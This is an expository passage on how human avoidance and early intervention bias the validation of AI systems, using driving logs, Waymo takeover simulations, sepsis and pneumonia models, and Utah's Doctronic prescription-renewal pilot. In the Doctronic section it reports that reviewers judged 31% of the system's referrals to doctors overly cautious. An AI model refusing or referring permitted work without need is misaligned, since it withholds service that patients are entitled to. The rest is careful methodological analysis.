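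A study can handle the disagreement by requiring both kinds of evidence. *First and second eye cataract surgery and driver self-regulation among older drivers*, for example, counted a patient as avoiding night driving only if the patient reported no night driving and the recorder in the car confirmed it.

Night driving still appears in the logs on which developers test automated cars, because other people drive at night. A situation disappears from pooled records only if nearly everyone avoids it. A questionnaire about ordinary habits is a poor way to find such situations, because whoever writes the questions has to think of them first. The surveys are good evidence that drivers choose their own conditions, but only indirect evidence about the situations that worry Koopman.

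### How the choice of conditions hides a weakness

A study of older drivers shows more clearly how selection affects the evidence. In *Left Turns by Older Drivers With Vision Impairment*, Swain, McGwin and colleagues (2021) used in-car video to record 151 drivers aged 70 or over for six months. Analysts who did not know how well each driver could see rated 473 randomly chosen left turns at four-way junctions. They judged 265 unsafe, for reasons such as a late signal, poor lane keeping or misjudging the traffic.

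Drivers with slow visual processing or a damaged field of vision made fewer unsafe turns than other drivers in the study. Earlier studies in simulators and formal driving assessments had suggested the opposite. Swain and co-authors suggest that people who know they see badly are more careful in everyday life. In an assessment, the examiner chooses the route, but in everyday driving the driver can wait for a bigger gap in the traffic or go out at another time. Of the turns in the study, 93% took place in daylight and 80% in clear or partly cloudy weather. Someone with only the recordings of everyday driving might conclude that poor eyesight makes people turn more safely.

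The sample was small, with about three turns per driver, and more than 90% of the participants had some eye condition. Even so, the direction of the result is a reason to be wary of validating a system on everyday driving records, because those records reflect the drivers' caution, which the system will not have.

In the AAA Foundation's 2024 analysis of 44 million miles of driving, drivers who avoided more kinds of situation did not have lower rates of hard braking or crashes after the researchers adjusted for distance, health and driving patterns. Avoidance may have little effect, or it may bring drivers who would otherwise be worse than average back to the average. The data are not enough to tell which, partly because the participants were mostly healthy and the avoidance score did not include how often they avoided each situation. The crash rates therefore do not show how dangerous the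 avoided situations would have been.

### Driver assistance on easier roads

Drivers also choose when to use automated assistance. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, examined the crash rates Tesla publishes for its cars. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, but not both.

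An invented example shows why simply comparing crash rates with and without assistance misleads. Suppose a car crashes 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles on other roads, whether or not the assistance is on. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, the assisted crash rate is 0.65 per million miles. If they do 40% of their unassisted miles on motorways, the unassisted rate is 1.4. The assistance appears to cut the crash rate by more than half, though it has no effect.

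Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted for road type and driver age when comparing Level 1 and Level 2 driving. He took the mix of roads from a study that recorded everyday driving in the same car models, and drivers' ages from surveys of car owners. He needed outside data because manufacturers report crash rates by their own definitions and release little of the underlying data.

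Road type and age capture only part of the choice. A driver on a motorway may turn the system off at roadworks or in heavy rain, and those miles then count as unassisted motorway driving. The driver may also take over just in time when the car drifts towards a barrier, so the system's failure never appears in the crash count. To correct for either, a researcher would need to know when each driver switched the system on and off, what the road was like then and what the car was about to do.

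Tesla could in principle provide a more direct test of how much supervision contributes, because it sells software that customers must supervise and also runs a robotaxi service. Researchers would need crash and mileage data for both, broken down by place and time. NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to report crashes but not mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in the vehicle-safety conference paper *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that as of December 2025 only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis of its driverless cars. Even with full data from Tesla, a gap between the two crash rates would reflect differences in streets, hours and software as well as the absence of a supervisor.

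### Waymo's simulation of what takeovers prevented

Professional test drivers keep more of a car's failures out of its record than customers do, because their job is to watch for trouble. In Koopman and Latronico's formula, visible failures depend on how often the supervisor fails to rescue the car, so using it requires a figure for the failures that supervisors prevented. Waymo tried to supply one in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles without an operator up to September 2020.

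For each takeover, Waymo's engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the operator intervened, along with the recorded sensor data. They then simulated the next few seconds and checked whether the car would have collided with any other road user.

An overlap did not always mean a crash, because the other road user might have reacted. Suppose the software would have braked for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to slow down, so in a simple replay that driver's car runs into the back of the simulated one. In such cases the engineers replaced the other road user's recorded movements with those predicted by a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. They had calibrated the model on real crashes and near misses.

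Less than 0.1% of all takeovers, 27 in total, led to a simulated contact, though many takeovers had nothing to do with safety. Waymo's cars also had 20 real contacts, two of which would have been somewhat worse if the operator had not intervened. Schwall and colleagues counted those two by their simulated outcomes, for totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
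|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

There was one contact about every 310,000 miles on the road, or one about every 130,000 miles with the simulated contacts included. The operators also changed which kinds of contact appeared in the record. Most of the actual contacts involved another driver running into the back of a stationary car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Nearly all the contacts at crossings and turns occurred only in simulation, as did five of the eight that were serious enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle. An engineer who saw only the actual contacts would have had little reason to look at junctions.

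According to Waymo, other road users broke a rule or drove badly in nearly all 47 events. This is relevant to who was to blame, but it does not change how the takeovers affect the count.

The result depends on how the engineers modelled other people. Their model gave a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers differ and are sometimes distracted. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour because the engineers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. A more alert driver might have swerved. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened and that some takeovers they classed as harmless might have led to collisions. They also modelled only the first impact. They report that any later impact was no worse than the first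 in about 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in such conditions, and in 95% of the fatal ones.

Waymo ran each takeover simulation with the software that had been in the car at the time, a practice other developers could copy. The company had since improved its software by studying the same takeovers, so testing the new version on them would have made it look better than it was.

A simulation of a few seconds can show a collision that was about to happen, but not the consequences of a decision the operator made much earlier. If the operator takes over as the car approaches roadworks and drives through them, the log contains no automated driving through the roadworks for a simulation to extend. The method also doesn't cover conditions outside the operating limits. Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix kept to roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less and did not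 run in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall and colleagues also point out that 6.1 million miles were too few to estimate how often serious injuries would occur.

Waymo's operators are not typical drivers either, because the company chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. A car owner who supervises similar software on the way home from work will probably intervene in time less often.

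### Matching human crash rates to a robotaxi's streets and hours

Once the supervisor has gone, researchers usually judge a robotaxi service by comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers. Human rates vary by street and hour, so the comparison depends on where and when the robotaxis drive. Chen and colleagues addressed this in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) by reweighting police-reported crash rates. If *w*ᵢ is the share of the robotaxis' miles in a given place and period *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the human crash rate there, the matched benchmark is

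*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

Human crash rates can be reweighted to match where an autonomous fleet drives, which is importance weighting applied to the human side of the comparison. In a hypothetical city, people crash once per million miles in quiet districts, where they do 70% of their driving, and three times per million in busy ones, so the citywide rate is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 60% of its driving in the busy districts should be compared with a human rate of 2.2. If the fleet had 1.9 crashes per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers against the citywide rate but better against the matched one.

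The effect in San Francisco was of similar size. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Chen's team studied an automated fleet that began testing in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved towards denser, riskier streets, and the matched benchmark rose to more than 30% above the county average. A single fixed average would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers at first and understated it later.

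Earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, calculated separate human crash rates for motorways and surface streets in urban areas of Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas, broken down by crash type and severity.

A fair comparison needs comparable crashes as well as comparable miles. Many published statistics count a collision between two cars as one crash, while a robotaxi operator counts each of its cars that was in a crash. If all crashes involved two cars, the published rate would be half the rate per vehicle, and a robotaxi fleet as safe as human drivers would seem to crash twice as often. Minor contacts also distort the comparison. Schwall and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that people fail to report 60% of crashes that damage only property, so Waymo's 47 contacts, some at walking pace, cannot fairly be compared with police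 figures.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash rates can be studied only for operators that publish their mileage. It instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with that for human drivers, which requires no mileage but gives no overall rate. A related technique, induced exposure, estimates miles driven from the number of crashes of a type that the technology should not affect. Researchers have used it to study automatic emergency braking by counting how often other drivers hit the equipped cars from behind. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues doubt that it can work for driverless cars, because software that does all the driving affects every type of crash, including those in which the car is hit from behind.

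Developers can also choose which human drivers to compare a system with. An average crash rate includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Goodall has estimated a rate for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, by adjusting overall crash rates with risk ratios from studies of everyday driving. This standard is stricter and arguably more relevant for a developer whose test data come from careful people.

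A human benchmark matched by street and hour still averages over the weather. Maze and colleagues found that 21% of Iowa's crashes happened in winter weather, which affected the roads only about 5% of the time. If the benchmark included those crashes, it would be about a fifth too high for a fleet that stayed in its depot during storms. It would be too low for a fleet that kept running while most people stayed at home. Researchers can correct for this by also matching on weather, provided that enough people drove in bad weather.

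Benchmarks can compare robotaxis with human drivers only in conditions where both have driven. A street may have thousands of human trips on record at a given hour but none through standing water. If a robotaxi drives through the water and crashes, the crash counts against the fleet, but the human benchmark describes people who turned round.

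## Reanalysis of patient records: treated dangers, tests not ordered and drugs not given

When a driver turns round at a flooded road, the log has no data on what lay beyond that point. A patient's record usually continues after a doctor decides against a test or a treatment, so researchers can sometimes find out how the patient fared. But doctors routinely act early, so the recorded outcome often reflects the treatment they gave.

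### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

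The records contained many asthmatic patients but lacked ones whom doctors had sent home with pneumonia. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. A model trained on the records would predict a 5% death rate for them. Because about 11% of all the patients in the project's data died, the model would rank asthmatic patients as safer than average. If the hospital then sent them home, four times as many would die as the model predicted.

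Testing the model on more records from the same source would not reveal the mistake. Caruana and his co-authors trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 patients from the original project and tested it on another 4,352. It was the most accurate of the five they compared, and it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. The asthmatic patients in the test set had presumably received the same intensive care, so rating them as low-risk would have predicted their survival better than rating them as high-risk.

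The project's doctors caught the error because they could read the rule and it contradicted what they knew. Neural networks were the most accurate models available at the time, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method, for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

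The 2015 model partly supports this. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone changes the model. An expert can delete such a term or reverse its sign, but the right value has to come from medical knowledge because the records do not show how such patients do without the extra care.

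Nobody in the project measured how much of the effect came from intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, presents the doctors' explanation as only probable and includes a second cause, which is that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The distinction between the two causes matters if an AI system takes over admissions, because patients would still seek help early but would lose the benefit of intensive care if the system stopped sending them there.

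### The Epic sepsis model before and after doctors act

Early action can also make a prediction model look more capable than it is. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. The score uses the patient's record, including whether staff have given antibiotics, so it can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered them.

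Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before treatment began. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the highest score for each stay within a given period and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a patient who did not. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

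The strictest test counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and before staff ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests they suspected it. The table uses the Michigan hospital's alert threshold, a score of six or more.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
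|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the strictest test, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same as if the hospital had flagged patients at random. Evaluations of such models usually stop when the patient meets the criteria for sepsis, as in the second row, but by then staff had already ordered at least one of the four in 84.8% of sepsis cases. Half of the antibiotic orders came at least 55 minutes before the criteria were met.

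The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because it lost the clues that doctors had supplied, and partly because there is less information of every kind earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when staff first acted, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowers both models' AUROC equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall, and the loss of doctors' clues accounts for the other 0.06. This split is only rough, because the models differ in other ways.

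The length of the period may also affect the AUROC. A patient who never develops sepsis may stay for days and have many chances to reach a high score, while the strictest test cuts off patients with sepsis early. This would lower the AUROC, perhaps even below 0.5, without the model being any worse at a given moment.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical settings and published on its benefits for patients. Both findings can be true, because an alert that largely repeats a doctor's suspicion may still help on a busy ward by prompting a colleague to act. But a system that had to recognise sepsis without a doctor would not have the doctor's orders as evidence. A silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, would not remove this advantage, because doctors would still be placing the orders.

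The Michigan study covers one hospital, and experts disagree about how to define sepsis. It is still among the most direct measurements of how early action distorts validation, because it compares the same model's performance on the same patients with and without the period after people had begun to act.

### What the timing of a blood test predicts

A doctor's decision to order a test is informative even if the test finds nothing. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, an order was associated with the patient's survival about three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients whose doctors ordered a test were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol, they were more likely to, probably because doctors order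 those at routine check-ups.

For each kind of test, the researchers then compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing of the doctor's order did. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

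White blood cell counts illustrate why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Similarly, 78.9% of patients survived when a normal count came within a day of the previous test, compared with more than 95% when an abnormal count came at least a year after it.

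Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models. Some substances in the blood vary with the time of day, and whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the effect of the hour. Their data are from 2005 and 2006, so the exact figures may not apply to hospitals today.

The timing of tests reflects how a particular group of people work, which is a problem for validation. Suppose a hospital hands test ordering to a software agent, which schedules every patient's blood test for 4 am because the laboratory is quiet then. A prediction model that had learned to treat a 4 am test as a bad sign would now flag every patient. Measuring its accuracy on the old records would not reveal this problem, because the hour was a good predictor in those records.

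Selective testing also affects which patients' records a developer can use. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Severely ill patients, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A developer who discards thin records to get cleaner data will therefore test the system mostly on sick people. In winter driving, by contrast, there is less data on the dangerous conditions.

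Some researchers now measure this effect in their own models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* names doctors' suspicion as a source of bias in its data and includes control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. Developers can do this with data they already have, by checking how well a model predicts when given only which tests doctors ordered and when.

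### Patients whom doctors did not test for a heart attack

Agniel's study shows that test orders carry information, but not what an untested patient's result would have been. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) addressed that problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test or a catheter passed into the arteries. Of the patients tested, 14.6% were then treated for a blockage, which the researchers counted as a positive test.

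The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would be positive, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. They evaluated it on the quarter of patients they had kept out of the training data. It worked well for those whom doctors had tested, among whom the share of positive tests rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest.

When applied to untested patients, the same model implied that testing those at high predicted risk would have produced 2,738 more positive results. This is implausible, because doctors had found only 266 in the whole evaluation set. The model probably overestimated risk because it lacked information that doctors had, such as how a patient looked and what an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) showed. The researchers had ECG recordings for some of the patients.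 When they added these to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for every one of the untested patients it had ranked highest.

This is a measured example of the error that can result when a developer assumes that the people missing from a dataset resemble those in it. The error was on the side of caution, so a system built on the first model would have ordered many needless tests, some of them invasive. Ordinary validation would have missed the problem because it would have checked the model's accuracy only on tested patients.

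Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days rather than guess their missing test results. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that doctors diagnosed late. Overall, 1.1% of untested patients had such an event, below the 2% at which widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test. In the highest of ten risk groups, which contained 0.15% of untested patients, the figure was 15.6%, and in the next group it was 6.8%. So although the model exaggerated the risk of untested patients in general, it also found some who were in danger.

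Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in many high-risk patients who did not have an ECG. Emergency staff do an ECG for almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, so the researchers looked at patients without one to check whether doctors had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. Among those in the highest-risk quarter of the scale, 4.3% had an event.

The study also uses a natural experiment: doctors test more patients on some emergency shifts than on others, and for a given hour and day, which shift a patient gets is close to random. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts with the least, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Across all patients, the shift had no detectable effect on deaths.

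Variation between people who do the same job can supply some of the missing cases. If one team avoids a situation and another does not, the second team's records show what happens in it. But this method doesn't work for situations that every team avoids, and the researchers say they can draw no conclusion about patients who would go untested even on the shifts that test the most.

The results also show that the human filter can reflect mistakes as well as sound judgement. Koopman's drivers slow down before a bend for a good reason, and an AI system that copied them would be safer for it. But some of the gaps in these hospital records come from doctors' oversights. A system that agreed with the doctors about whom to leave untested would have repeated those oversights, and doing so would have raised its agreement score.

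### The "AI Clinician" and doses that doctors seldom gave

Patient records include the outcomes of people who were not tested, but it is harder to estimate how patients would have done on a treatment they did not receive. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues attempted this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). Their system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorts patients into 750 states according to their condition, and every four hours it chooses one of 25 dose combinations, based on five levels for each treatment.

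The system learned its policy (its rule for choosing doses) from the records of intensive-care patients, with a reward if the patient lived and a penalty if the patient died. Its developers used 17,083 admissions to build and select the model and tested it on another 79,073 from other American hospitals. Compared with the doctors in the records, it recommended less fluid and more use of vasopressors.

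The system treated no patients in this study. The researchers estimated how well its choices would have worked by using importance weighting on whole courses of treatment, so that patients whose doctors gave the recommended doses counted most. By this estimate, the system did better than the doctors. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

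Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) set out the main statistical objection to such evaluations in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. The more a policy departs from what doctors do, and the longer the treatment lasts, the fewer patients will have received treatment that matches it. The estimate can then rest on a handful of patients, even in a database of tens of thousands. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the sepsis study also helped write these guidelines, so the objection was largely common ground.

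Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors gave the recommended doses 60% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, they would follow the whole course in about 1 case in 10,000, or about eight of the 79,073 admissions. The 60% is invented for illustration, and real matches would cluster in some patients, but a weighted estimate of the recommended doses' results would still have very large variance because they overlap so little with the treatment doctors gave.

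Clustering can also make the policy look good whether or not its advice for very sick patients is sound. A patient who is already recovering needs little fluid and no vasopressors, so doctors and the system may both choose the lowest doses at every step. Patients whose treatment matches throughout are therefore likely to be healthier and more likely to survive. The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched may be misleading for a similar reason. Doctors give very large doses to patients who are close to death, so if a system recommends moderate doses, they will tend to differ from the doses given to patients who die.

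Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also raised the shortage of matching patients in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* They also examined the treatment that the system proposed for individual patients. This is useful because an average over many admissions can look favourable even when the advice for a particular patient would alarm a doctor.

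As a precaution, the developers excluded any dose that doctors had chosen fewer than five times for patients in the same clinical state, so the system could not recommend something wholly untried. They also chose among 500 candidate models by comparing the lower confidence limits of their estimated performance, which favours models with better support in the data. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician* (2019) gives a fuller account of their methods in response to published commentary. The five-case rule ensures overlap with doctors' choices at each separate step, but the system may still recommend a course of 18 doses that no patient has ever received in full.

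In *Assuring the Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, defined four kinds of hazardous decision in treating sepsis, based on expert opinion and earlier research. The AI Clinician recommended three of these less often than doctors had chosen them, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with penalties for hazardous choices. Checking for predefined hazards does not require matching patients, because experts can judge a recommendation as dangerous without knowing anyone's outcome. However, it covers only dangers that the experts thought of, and doctors may sometimes have had good reasons, missing from the records, for a decision that looks hazardous.

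Prospective work has begun with the doctors who would use the system. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI recommendation changed the doses they chose. Doctors who follow the AI's advice are a weaker safeguard when that advice is bad. The study does not show whether patients would live longer on the recommended doses. Finding that out would require giving patients those doses in a trial.

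### Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

The AI Clinician was designed to advise doctors, but an AI system made by Doctronic is meant to renew prescriptions by itself. Utah began a 12-month pilot of the system in January 2026. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved such a programme. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived its own requirements and that the federal drug regulator had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

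The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled or addictive substances. The company also excluded all injected drugs.

At the launch, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) traces the figure to a study of urgent-care video and telephone consultations, in which the system reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Urgent care deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal requires deciding whether a drug that someone has taken for months or years is still safe and useful. People who think they are having a heart attack or a stroke are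 also unlikely to book a remote consultation, so the sample probably left out many of the most dangerous urgent cases.

The pilot itself has a better design. In its first phase, covering the first 250 patients, a doctor must authorise every renewal. The cases are requests that people make to the AI system, so they include anyone who turns to it because their own doctor has refused a refill. Such a person would appear in ordinary clinic records only as a refill that did not happen. The mix of cases in the pilot is therefore much closer to what the system will later handle than the mix in any set of old records.

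Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. Reviewers agreed with 69% of the system's clinical referrals and called the remaining 31% overly cautious.

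The 97% is a lenient measure because a renewal counts as correct if either doctor approves of it. The first reviewer hesitated over 9% of the renewals, and the second shared the doubt in about a third of those cases. So 3% of recommended renewals, or about 2 in every 100 requests, had the support of neither doctor on the available information. The reviewers work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

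#### What the first phase could not test

Agreement between the system and a doctor is weak evidence when both rely on the same incomplete information. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. A patient might feel well even though their kidneys have deteriorated since their last blood test. They could answer every question honestly, and the system could recommend renewal and the reviewer agree. A family doctor with the full record might have noticed that a blood test was overdue and refused to renew the drug until it was done.

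Some reviewers did notice gaps of this sort: TechTarget reports that when they held back a renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the state should make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. It weighs the advantages of access against the fact that clinicians across the country routinely renew prescriptions with limited information. That comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a clinician who knows a patient may remember things that no form covers.

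The first phase also cannot show what happens when nobody checks the system's decisions, because the reviewing doctor is a backup, like the safety driver in a test car. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the pilot, after about three months, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. The disagreements between the system and its reviewers are more informative. Doctronic rated each disagreement it reported as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk.

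A small sample can miss rare dangers. If 250 patients each make one request and the system recommends renewal for 72% of them, reviewers will have 180 renewals to examine. Even if all 180 were harmless, reviewers could rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of harm above about 1.7%. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously dangerous, they would have an 84% chance of seeing none. The 250 requests would also average fewer than two per drug on the list, and since some drugs are far more common than others, reviewers may never see a request for many of them.

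Some harms take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes a letter in which the state's Medical Licensing Board argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A reviewer can find a single 90-day renewal reasonable, but the danger the Board describes comes from a series of renewals, each of which makes it easier for the patient to put off seeing a doctor.

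#### What the safeguards cover

The excluded drugs and decisions are operating limits that remove many of the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm. They are easy to enforce, because software can check a drug's name against a list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says hard stops prevent the system from authorising controlled substances. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

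For drugs on the permitted list, safety depends on the system recognising when to hand a case to a clinician. ACDIS, an association for clinical documentation specialists, says the reasons for a handover include new laboratory work and complications. Pharmacists are a second check, since they can see that an AI issued a renewal and, according to Healthesystems, can refer any such renewal to a Doctronic doctor. These checks do little for the patient whose kidneys have deteriorated, because neither the system nor the pharmacist has any sign of the problem.

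Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since reviewers thought some of its referrals were too cautious. This would make the service more useful, but the system would then decide cases that it has so far left to doctors. The first-phase agreement figures come from the more cautious version. The company would have to review decisions again to find out whether the new version still refers the patients it should, especially in cases where the two versions differ.

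The company plans to reduce human review to 10% of cases in the second phase and to a random sample in the third. If the system then made 20 dangerous renewals, a 10% check would include two of them on average, with a 12% chance of including none. Random checks are a sound way to estimate how often the system errs, but they protect few individual patients and will miss a rare kind of error unless the number of renewals is large. Directing more of the checks to renewals that involve unusual drugs, long gaps since the last examination or patients with several illnesses would find such errors sooner.

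Eleven of the Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed its April letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, and later set up a joint working group with the Board. About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's programme also included pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

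## Driving experiments: replaying human logs and letting the system drive

Driving researchers can test a system's own choices more easily than medical researchers can, because they can let it drive in a simulator and compare the result with its score on recorded driving. In a replay (open-loop) test, the system receives recorded situations and the tester compares its choices with the recorded driver's. The system's choices don't affect the next image, which comes from wherever the recorded car went. In an interactive (closed-loop) test, its actions determine what it meets next. A system that does well in replay but badly when it drives has probably met something that the recordings lacked.

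### How a small error grows

Suppose a developer trains a network to copy human steering from camera images. People keep close to the middle of their lane, so nearly all the images show the road from there. When the network drives, it steers a little too far left, and a second later the car is 30 centimetres from where a person would have been. The view from there is rare in the logs, so the network is more likely to steer wrongly again. The next error takes the car to a position from which the logs contain no images. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes this sequence in general terms. In a replay test, the first error would lower the score slightly, and the next recorded image would still show the road from the middle of the lane.

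Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much harm this can do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result for an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. If a system that copies the expert chooses a different action with probability ε, and a journey has *H* steps, then its expected loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of

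min(*H*, ε*H*²).

Here ε is the error rate on the expert's own data, which a replay test can measure. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is about ε, and in the worst case the system never recovers, so every later step is lost too. Adding up the expected lost steps over the whole journey gives about ε*H*²/2, which explains the square.

A car that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong loses up to half a step on average in a 10-second drive. In a 100-second drive it loses up to about 50 steps, so a drive ten times as long can lose a hundred times as much. If the car always recovered within 20 steps, the expected losses would be at most 0.2 and 2 steps, which grow only in proportion to the length of the drive.

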